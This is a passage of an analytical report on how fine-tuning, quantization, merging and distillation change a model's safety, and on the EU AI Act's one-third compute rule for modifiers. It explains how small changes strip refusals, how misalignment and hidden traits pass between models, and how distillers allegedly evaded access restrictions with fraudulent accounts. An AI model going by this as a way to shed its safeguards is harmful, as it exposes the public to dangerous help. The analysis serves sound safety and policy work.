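| Original | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| 8 bits | 0.700 | −0.309 | 0.121 | 0.259 | −0.039 | 0.072 |
| 4 bits | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

If every input to these weights is 1, the output is 0.80 with the original weights, about 0.805 with the 8-bit version, and 0.90 with the 4-bit version. In a real model, thousands of such errors partly cancel, but the remaining error shifts the scores the model uses to pick each next piece of text.

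Whether a shift matters depends on how close the decision was. Consider only two possible openings for an answer, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to comply, and let $m$ be the refusal's score minus the other's. The probability of refusing is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

With $m = 4$, the model refuses 98.2% of the time. If rounding lowers $m$ by 0.7, it refuses 96.4% of the time, a change few people would notice. With $m = 0.5$, the same reduction lowers the probability of refusal from 62% to 45%, so a model that always picks the more likely opening switches from always refusing to always complying.

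*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a study by Razan and Shivam which found that 4-bit rounding breaks the refusals that were weakest in the full-precision model. Rounding caused more reversals than random noise in the weights predicted. This is a reason not to dismiss rounding as harmless, and it means the average size of the errors is not enough to estimate the damage.

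The number of bits per weight is a poor predictor of how much quantization changes a model's refusal rate. In another study cited there, by Kadadekar, a popular 4-bit format called Q4_K_M never changed the rate by more than 3 percentage points. Other builds changed it by up to 57 points. Those builds either were GGUF files with only 2 or 3 bits per weight or used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that run sample text through the model to decide how to round. So two widely used tools could have given D equally small files with very different refusal rates.

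*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise* tested quantized builds of two small chat models. At 8 bits, it found no clear change in any build. At 4 bits, some builds of Llama-3.2-3B shifted when the model generated its own opening, while some builds of Qwen2.5-3B shifted only when the test fixed the opening. Finding no change on one kind of test evidently does not mean there will be none on another. Since both models have only about 3 billion parameters, these results may not hold for models ten or a hundred times larger. Other researchers found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

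Quantization doesn't always make a model less safe. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes earlier findings that compression can accidentally strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit rounding sometimes preserves or even improves a model's trustworthiness. It also cites evidence that 4-bit models keep much of their practical quality while remaining considerably vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safeguards. This could mislead D's customers, who will see that the model still works well and may assume the safeguards survived too.

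The formula also shows how quantization can remove a safeguard that an earlier change weakened. Suppose A's model refuses a certain request with $m = 4$, and B's fine-tuning on harmless data lowers this to 0.5. B tests the model and it still refuses. D's rounding then lowers $m$ by another 0.7, to −0.2, and the model complies. The same rounding would have made almost no difference to A's original model. B removed nearly all of the safety margin, but someone who only counted refusals after each step would attribute the failure to D, because the model still refused after B's change.

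Rounding a model's weights cannot plausibly give it knowledge of a new subject, because the process adds no information. Its main effect on dangerous capabilities is to make them available on cheaper machines.

### Merging

The merging formula given earlier takes each fine-tune's difference from the shared base model, called a task vector ($\tau_i = W_i - W_0$), multiplies it by $\lambda_i$, and adds the result to the base. A plain average of two fine-tunes has $\lambda = 1/2$ for each. Larger values add more of a fine-tune's effect. People use negative values, which subtract the effect, to make a model forget something. Merging works because fine-tunes of one base model stay so close to it that their changes can often coexist. Averaging the weights of unrelated models would produce a useless model.

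Halving a task vector halves the change in the weights, but not necessarily the change in behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested the safety of merges between two versions of the same model, a pretrained one that mostly continues text and an instruction-tuned one that follows requests and has safety training. The researchers merged the two versions of Google's Gemma-3-12B, and those of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, in proportions from 10% to 90%. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, the safety scores fell as the pretrained version's share grew, then levelled off around the pretrained version's own score, somewhere between 43% and 60%. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the scores hardly moved, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

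This result cleanly separates safeguards from capability. Both parent models and every mixture of them had the knowledge, and only the behaviour changed. In the terms of the previous section, a modifier who merges models this way removes a safeguard and adds no ability.

The researchers also argue that a merge of this kind is always at least as safe as the pretrained version, and that it adds no new risk because the pretrained version is already public. This may not follow. A multiple-choice test measures knowledge, and a pretrained version that scores well may still be poor at following requests. A merge that follows requests well and seldom refuses could be more useful to an attacker than either of the models it combines. The argument also covers only merges between two versions of one developer's model. C merged B's fine-tune with E's, and neither is a public model with a known level of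 safety.

Merged models can inherit a parent's bad behaviour, and much research goes into preventing this. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a technique called DARE that drops a random part of each fine-tune's changes before merging. Studies suggest that this reduces the spread of misaligned behaviour. Merging can also restore safety that fine-tuning has eroded, as one group did by merging the lost behaviour back in. C may therefore have made B's model safer or less safe, depending on which models C merged and in what proportions.

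A merged model can also do things that neither parent does. Networks multiply numbers through many layers, so changes in different layers can reinforce each other. Suppose a network has just two weights in a row, so that its output is $w_1 \times w_2 \times$ input, and it complies with a dangerous request when the output exceeds 2.1 for an input of 1. In A's model both weights are 1, so the output is 1. B doubles the first weight and E doubles the second, so each of their models outputs 2. Averaging their models gives two weights of 1.5 and an output of 2.25. The merged model therefore complies with a request that both parents refuse, even though it contains only half of each change.

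People who merge models often rely on this kind of interaction. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a Japanese-language model with two models tuned for mathematics. The merged model solved about half of a set of Japanese maths problems, while none of the three original models solved more than a third. If useful skills can combine like that, harmful ones presumably can too, so C cannot rely on clean test reports from B and E. According to the survey, a merged model's safety may also vary with how much capability a task requires, so an average safety score for the merged model could mislead C too.

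### Distillation

The simplest way to train a student model on a teacher's answers is to use the fine-tuning loss above, with those answers in place of $y$. A modifier who can see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token can use a richer loss:

$$L = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here $t$ runs over the positions in the text and $v$ over the possible tokens at that position, while $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities given the text so far. If the teacher gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss at that position is about 0.085. The loss is zero when the probabilities match exactly. The student learns more from each example with this version, because it is also trained on the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens.

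*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading laboratories set up, says that distillation transfers capabilities "with minimal performance loss". It calls distillation authorised when it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence. Authorised distillers can use the teacher model's probabilities or even its internal activity, whereas outsiders usually get only the text of its answers.

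Safeguards transfer less reliably than skills when one model is distilled from another. The student model learns from the teacher model's answers, which include refusals only if someone asked the teacher for something dangerous. A company that collects a million answers about software will get plenty of programming skill and hardly any refusals. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that the safeguards on its Claude models do not carry over to unauthorised copies. It also reports, from the company's own research, that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about either. It attributes this to distillation passing on general reasoning ability, which helps with nearly every task. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion and gives no figures for it, but it is consistent with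 how distillation works.

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody could find in the data. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. The experimenters told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes showed the same obsession, answering unrelated questions with phrases like "Purrfect!" In an owl version, the share of answers naming the owl as the model's favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. The team transmitted broad misalignment in the same way, even after removing numbers with sinister associations.

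The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A plausible explanation is that the change that gave the teacher its trait also left slight traces in its numbers, and a student with the same starting weights can most easily reproduce those traces by changing its own weights in a similar way. A similar change would not be the easiest way for a student with different starting weights to reproduce them.

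*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from the low-rank adapters used in the fine-tuning. Its experiments cover open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. However, Cloud's team found the effect most reliably on that service, with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Even if the effect were confined to adapters, it would matter, because adapters were the largest group in the network of derived models that Wei and colleagues mapped. If B uses another fine-tune of A's model to write training data, B may import a fault that no inspection of the data would reveal. B could still catch the fault by testing the trained model for it.

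### Distillation without permission

In the cases so far, the teacher's developer either took part willingly or at least released its weights knowing that others would build on them. In 2026 the leading American laboratories alleged that Chinese competitors had secretly distilled the laboratories' closed models, in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this adversarial distillation, meaning the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another.

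In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

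In its September report, Anthropic made a much larger accusation against Alibaba, alleging more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and the use of the results in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The same month, a joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their development work. On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

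Outsiders cannot easily judge how much of this is true. Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners, but the public cannot check this evidence. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to people at Moonshot. In July, American officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations.

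Some of the dates in the government advisory also look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch, but not how it could have distilled the other two models before they were released.

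China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusations as groundless. It argues that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This is true of distillation in general, and Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, but the argument doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

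Training on these exchanges would take little compute, even if every figure is right. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens. For a student trained on 15 trillion tokens, one pass over that material would add 2% to its training compute. The 16 million exchanges alleged in February, across all three companies, would add about 0.2%. These estimates exclude the compute Anthropic used to produce the answers. The distiller paid retail prices for that compute, if it paid at all.

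Suppose laboratory T runs a closed model, S secretly distils it and releases the weights of the resulting student model, and someone uses the student to plan an attack that T's model would have refused to help with. T is probably a factual cause if the student could not have helped without being trained on the answers of T's model. But this is hard to show when the student had many teacher models. The advisory lists twelve models from four American companies as sources for DeepSeek alone, and removing any one of them might have changed very little.

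S might argue that T should share the responsibility because it created the dangerous ability and sold access to it. The rule on intervening acts gives T only an incomplete defence. S acted freely and, if the accusations are accurate, fraudulently, but the rule usually requires an intention to cause the harm, and S presumably wanted a competitive product, not a cyberattack. T's better defence is that it was not careless. It kept the weights private, put safeguards on the model and tried to keep S out. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. A laboratory that noticed such traffic but allowed it because the accounts were paying would have a weaker defence.

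S has much less of an excuse. It chose which answers to collect, it knew or should have known that few of them would be refusals, and it was the only party able to add safeguards before the weights became public. It therefore seems right to treat S as the student's first developer, with all the duties of that role, whether or not T's accusation is true. T may also have a separate claim against S for taking the outputs, but winning it would not help the victim of the attack.

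Qwen is the most common starting point for new fine-tunes, so if Anthropic is right, thousands of later modifiers have been building on abilities that came partly from Claude. They can't tell which abilities those are, and knowing wouldn't help them much, because the model they start from has whatever safeguards Alibaba gave it.

### The four kinds compared

The compute column gives shares of the base model's training compute, or of the student's own in the case of distillation.

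| Kind | Compute used | What can change | Do a parent's weights survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One part in 400,000 for Alpaca on Llama 2; about one part in 6 million for the insecure-code data; more for heavy retraining | Refusals weaken even with harmless data; narrow bad data can cause broad misbehaviour; the model can learn new subjects | Yes, slightly altered, or intact beside a separate adapter |
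| Quantization | Less than one part in a trillion for plain rounding | No clear change in refusals at 8 bits; at 4 bits or fewer, anything from almost none to 57 points | Yes, in rounded form |
| Merging | Less than one part in a trillion | Refusals can weaken or recover; skills and faults can combine into something neither parent had | Yes, blended with those of the other parents |
| Distillation | About 2% for the largest alleged campaign, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange; up to a full training run for a student built from nothing | Skills pass to the student; refusals mostly do not; hidden traits can pass between models with the same base | None of the teacher's; the student's own starting weights do, if it had any |

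## The European Union's one-third rule

The European Union relies mainly on compute to decide when a modifier takes on a developer's duties, even though a small amount of compute can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published this rule in July 2025 because the AI Act has no test for when a modifier becomes a provider.

### The gap in the AI Act

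The Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on one party, the provider. It deals more fully with changes to AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) explains that under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. The Act has no equivalent articles on modifying models.

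The AI Act comes closest to answering this in two recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. According to recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new model. Under recital 109, the duties of someone who modifies a model should cover only the modification. Neither recital gives a minimum size for the change. Read literally, they could make B a provider for fine-tuning A's model on 10 million tokens, and D a provider for rounding the weights. They could also make providers of hundreds of thousands of people who have uploaded a fine-tune or a compressed copy.

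The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the gap in paragraphs 60 to 71. They borrow an idea from the EU's handbook on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk, as the Act defines it, comes only from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

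The Commission does not explain how to measure a significant change in any of these. Its "indicative criterion" is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This is a compute-fraction test, but officially it serves as evidence that the model has changed significantly.

The European Commission's official pages differ on how firmly the criterion binds. In one set of answers to common questions, the Commission presents it as a plain rule, under which modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. In another, run by its AI Act help desk, the Commission keeps the word "indicative". The guidelines also have a compute criterion for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all, and there the Commission states that a model below the line can exceptionally count. It does not state this for modifiers,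 although it does require a case-by-case assessment. B's lawyer would probably tell B not to worry, but could not rule out a different view from the Commission or, eventually, from the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

### The Commission's reasons

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model enough to justify new duties. The modifier should document the model's new properties because regulators and companies building on the model may need to know about them. Training on this scale also normally involves a lot of new data, so it is reasonable to require a copyright policy and a public summary of that data.

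For models with systemic risk, the Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should assess it. This resembles foreseeability in the law of causation, except that the Commission uses compute to judge what the original provider could have foreseen.

That is a doubtful use of compute. If a company trains a model on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary Japanese text, the first developer could predict the main result fairly well: the model gets better at Japanese. But few people predicted that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code would make it malicious in conversations about other subjects. The argument works better for the documentation and copyright duties, because compute is at least a rough measure of how much data the modifier used.

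### How much training crosses the line

For ordinary fine-tuning, the share of compute is the ratio of new to original training tokens. A trained on 15 trillion tokens, so B would need more than 5 trillion to exceed one-third. B used 10 million, which is 1/500,000 of that amount. If B trained a low-rank adapter, the threshold would rise to 7.5 trillion tokens, because adapter training takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

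The European Commission also describes how to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. One of its examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. On one such chip, B's fine-tuning would take about 16 minutes. Crossing the one-third threshold would take about 15 years, or a little under six days on a thousand chips, so a hobbyist will not do it by accident.

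The Commission defends a relative threshold by arguing that the same amount of new data requires more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit in FLOP would therefore apply to modifiers of large models sooner. That is a good reason to adjust for the number of parameters, but the one-third rule also adjusts for the amount of original training data. The Commission's annex lists a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion. A modifier could train the first on 12 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, but the second on only 4 trillion. A heavily trained model may take more new data to change, but the experiments on safeguards give little support for such a large allowance. A few million tokens were enough to change both Llama 2 and a Qwen2.5 model, although the Qwen2.5 family had up to nine times as much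 original training data as Llama 2.

The one-third threshold is also imprecise, because providers may estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. If the estimates for the original training and the modification can each be off by 30%, a modifier who calculates exactly one third may have used anywhere from 18% to 62% of the original compute. This will rarely matter while most fine-tunes use less than a thousandth of the original compute, but it would matter to a company that planned its training to stop just below the threshold.

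### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier often cannot calculate the fraction because the first developer has not disclosed its training compute. The number of parameters is easy to find in a published model, but the number of training tokens is not. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed limit. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, the Commission's indicative level for calling a model general-purpose.

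The table compares the two limits for A's model and three hypothetical ones. The last model's compute is below $10^{25}$, but the Commission has placed it in the systemic-risk class by its own decision, as the Act allows.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Actual third | Substitute | Effect of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | about 7 times stricter |
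| A model just above the systemic-risk level | $10^{25}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | none |
| A much larger model | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 50 times stricter |
| A smaller model with systemic risk by decision | $4 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.5 times looser |

If A had kept its token count secret, B would become a provider after about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. For the model of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, ten thousand H100 chips would need more than a year to reach the actual third, but only about eight days to reach the substitute. Many well-funded companies could therefore reach the substitute, while hardly anyone could reach the actual third.

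The first developer can therefore change a modifier's legal position by publishing or withholding one number, without any change in the modification or its effects. A stricter limit is somewhat reasonable when less is known about the original model. But the modifier is then disadvantaged by the first developer's secrecy, and a first developer that wants others to share its duties has a slight reason to withhold the number. When the substitute limit is the looser one, as in the table's last row, the modifier may prefer not to look very hard for an estimate.

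### What a modifier owes after crossing

If B passed the one-third threshold, it would become a provider, but with limited duties. For a model without systemic risk, B would have to document the modification for regulators and for companies building on the model. B would also need a copyright policy and a public summary covering the new training data. If B were outside the EU, it would have to appoint a representative there. A would remain responsible for documenting the original training.

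B has fewer of these duties if it releases the model free of charge under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. B would then be exempt from the documentation and the representative, leaving only the copyright policy and the data summary. A hobbyist might have no duties, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, although that can include supplying them free of charge.

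None of this obliges B to check whether the model helps with cyberattacks. The technical documentation has to describe the testing and its results, but the Act does not require tests for dangerous capabilities in models without systemic risk. So even if B had used 5 trillion tokens and removed every refusal, B could comply with the model rules by describing the training data.

If the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The guidelines explicitly apply recital 109's limit to the documentation, the copyright policy and the data summary, but do not explain what it would mean for these heavier duties. The limit would be hard to apply to testing, because nobody can run a dangerous-capability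 test on a modification by itself. The modifier has to test the complete model, including abilities that came from the first developer.

### Who controls the weights

The one-third criterion applies only when someone other than the original provider changes the model. The April 2025 draft had the same threshold, along with a condition on combined compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the final text expressly limits the threshold to downstream actors. If A keeps training its own model, even with more compute than it used the first time, the result is legally the same model and A's duties continue.

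When a company sells fine-tuning through its interface, it can be unclear whether the company or the customer modified the model. In a footnote, the European Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. Because the company keeps the weights, it would then probably count as having modified its own model on the customer's behalf, and would have to keep its documentation up to date.

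This is sensible, because the company can supervise the change, but it means the same data can lead to different duties. If B uploads 10 million tokens to A's service, the change probably falls under A's continuing duties. If B downloads the weights and trains them on the same tokens, B is far below the one-third threshold, and no one has to document the change.

A cloud company that fine-tunes downloaded weights for a customer is harder to classify. It holds the weights, but it did not train the original model and it follows the customer's instructions. The Act's definition of a provider includes a party that has a model developed and then markets it under its own name, which suggests that the customer is the provider. The footnote about control suggests that the cloud company is. The European Commission advises looking at the contract, among other things, to see under whose authority the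 training took place.

### Changes that use little compute

The fine-tuning experiments that weakened safeguards all used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The run that weakened Llama 2's refusals with everyday instructions would have had to be more than 130,000 times longer to reach that threshold. Endal and colleagues likewise argue that the threshold may miss changes that take little compute but still substantially alter a model's risks. They add that the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, acknowledged such limitations.

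Since the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could ignore the compute and ask whether B's change was significant, but the answer might still be no. If B only removed the refusals, the model can do the same tasks about as well as before, so its generality and capabilities have hardly changed. A's model used about one fourteenth of the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so it probably has no systemic risk to change either. B could therefore make a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks start helping with them, without meeting any part of the Commission's test for becoming a provider.

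Removing the refusals from a more powerful model seems to clearly change its systemic risk, but a modifier's lawyer could use the guidelines to argue otherwise. The European Commission does not let a developer leave the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because the safeguards reduce a risk that the model still poses. The lawyer could say that if the model poses this risk regardless of its safeguards, removing them does not change the risk. The Commission would presumably answer that the amount of risk matters too, since it also refers to a modified model presenting "significantly different" systemic risk. That seems the better reading, but no court has confirmed it.

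Quantization uses too little compute to ever meet the criterion, even when the rounding greatly changes how often a model refuses. D could also argue, as B could, that the model's capabilities had not grown. D's argument would be weaker for a very capable model, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach, and a compressed copy can run on many more machines.

C's merge takes almost no compute, but the Commission's annex counts the compute behind all the merged weights toward the resulting model's cumulative total. The compute behind E's fine-tune includes all of A's training. If C had to count that as part of the modification, C would exceed the one-third threshold by averaging two files. The Commission probably did not intend this, since the passage concerns the model's total compute, not the size of a modification. The passage gives no example of a merge by a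 later party.

Distillation can give two very different answers, depending on whether the cost of producing the teacher's answers counts. Suppose someone trains A's model on 300 billion tokens of answers from a closed model with 400 billion parameters. The training takes $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 2% of A's compute. Producing the answers takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token:

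$$2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 2.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is exactly a third of A's compute, so the two together would exceed one third. But for a model without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, so the modifier stays at 2%. For a model with systemic risk, the compute used to generate private training data also counts, even for data the modifier later discards. To calculate that compute, the modifier would need to know the teacher's size, which the owner of a closed model usually keeps secret. The compute that trained the teacher doesn't count in either case, although the skills came from that training.

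The one-third rule matters less for a student model trained from scratch. S, the laboratory that secretly distilled T's closed model in the earlier example, is the provider of its own new model if that model is general-purpose. A small student can fall outside this classification, however much it learned from a powerful teacher. For example, training a student with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens uses $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, just under the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission could still treat it as general-purpose if it does an unusually wide range of tasks for its size.

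### The case for the rule

The rule's main advantage is that a modifier can apply it before starting. B can work out the planned compute in a minute, without running safety tests or arguing about which tests are fair. Companies want this certainty. Endal and colleagues describe a firm that sold chatbots built on GPT-4 and was unsure whether it had become the provider of a general-purpose model, even though it had only written prompts and connected the model to documents. The firm had used no training compute, so the rule gives an immediate answer. After taking advice, the firm concluded that it was not a provider but kept technical documentation anyway.

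The rule also exempts many people from these duties. Most of the fine-tunes on Hugging Face are presumably harmless. If every uploader needed a copyright policy and a data summary, regulators would receive a huge amount of paperwork about models that hardly anyone uses, and many hobbyists would stop publishing. In the European Commission's view, a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. This is a strong argument against giving every modifier the full set of duties, but a weaker one against a small duty, such as running a standard refusal test after fine-tuning a popular model, which would take B less than an afternoon.

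Endal and colleagues, who advise or run companies that use AI, are less impressed by the promised certainty. They call the threshold's usefulness limited, partly because downstream firms may struggle to measure compute. This objection is stronger for companies near the threshold than for B, whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred thousand without changing the answer. Companies near the threshold would also face the heaviest consequences for a mistake.

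The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute. But the threshold rises with the compute used to train the original models, so the number of such providers will grow only if the compute used for modifications grows faster. This could happen if companies put much more of their effort into training that builds on published weights.

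### The rule in December 2026

The one-third criterion appears to be unchanged since the European Commission published it. The Commission's publication page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento, dates their enactment to November 2025, perhaps because the July document approved the content of a draft. The summary's account of the criterion and both substitutes matches the July text.

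Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July 2026, gives two further dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The first is almost certainly an error for 18 July 2025, and the second might be the date of a revised web page. The update describes the same $10^{23}$ level and open-source exemptions as the 2025 text, and mentions no new rule for modifiers. The Commission's publication page does not list a 2026 version.

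A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Mayer Brown's summary, it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent. None of the changes in that summary fills the gap about modified models, so the answer still depends on guidelines that do not bind modifiers or courts. The Commission can revise or withdraw the guidelines, and has promised to review them as technology and enforcement experience require.

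The main change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies train their own base models, so their cases are unlikely to settle the question of when a modifier becomes a provider.

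A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold now may have to comply before the original developer does. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission accepts that this grace period can also cover a model released today, if the same provider built it from the same original training run. But another company that used enough computing power to cross the threshold when retraining such a model in 2026 would be the provider of a new model. Recital 109 suggests that this company could meet its duties by adding to the original model's documentation, but the first developer may not have written it yet. Endal and colleagues list this problem among the questions the guidelines leave open.

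## Tests that add up compute over the whole chain

The one-third rule compares a modification with the model it started from. A *summed-compute test* instead adds the compute of the base model and of every later change, and compares the total with a fixed limit $L$:

$$C_0 + C_1 + \dots + C_n > L$$

Here $C_0$ is the compute that trained the base model and each $C_i$ is the compute of one later change.

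The two kinds of test can disagree. Suppose a first developer trains a model with $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and a modifier trains it further with $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. The modification equals 31% of the original compute, just under a third, but the total is $1.05 \times 10^{25}$, above the $10^{25}$ at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Conversely, if a modifier retrained A's model, which took $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with another $3 \times 10^{23}$, the modification would equal 42% of the original compute, well over a third, but the total would be about a tenth of the AI Act's threshold.

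Unlike a compute-fraction test, which measures how much training the modifier did, a summed-compute test measures all the training the final model has had. A regulator who mainly worries about the most capable models has good reason to prefer the sum, because a model's abilities come from all of its training, whoever did it.

### The change that first crosses the limit

Taken literally, the formula catches everyone who modifies a model that is already above the limit. If the base model took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a few seconds of fine-tuning produces a total above $10^{25}$, and so does rounding the weights to 4 bits. Thousands of hobbyists would have to assess systemic risks. To avoid this, the test needs a second condition, that the total was still within the limit before the change:

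$$C_0 + \dots + C_{i-1} \le L < C_0 + \dots + C_i$$

Under this test, only the change that first crosses the limit counts. A modifier who adds $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to a model trained with $9.99 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP meets the test despite contributing 0.2% of the total compute, while one who doubles the training compute of a model just above the limit does not. A regulator therefore needs another rule for models that start above the limit, and must justify placing the duties on whoever happens to cross it.

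The test also needs more accurate figures than developers may have. With the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows, the first developer's $8 \times 10^{24}$ could be anywhere from $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. At the top of that range, the model had crossed the limit before the modifier changed it.

### The condition that the Commission dropped

In April 2025 the Commission's AI Office asked for comments on a draft that contained a summed-compute test. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* listed two ways a modifier could become the provider of a model with systemic risk. One applied if the original model already had systemic risk and the modifier used more than a third of the $10^{25}$ FLOP limit, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The final guidelines kept the one-third fraction but applied it to the original model's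 compute instead.

A modifier of a model without systemic risk became a provider when the combined compute passed $10^{25}$, but only if they knew the original compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. Because this condition covered only models without systemic risk, it already included the first-crossing clause.

The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have looked for systemic risks, because the first developer of a model of $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP has no duty to do so. The draft therefore required the modifier to assess the whole model from the beginning, not only the modification, using any available information about the original.

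Hacker and Holweg approved of the condition because it stopped companies from avoiding the heavier duties by dividing development among several parties. This is true when the parties know how much compute each of them used. But the draft excused modifiers who could not know the first developer's compute, so a first developer could have protected its partners by keeping that figure secret.

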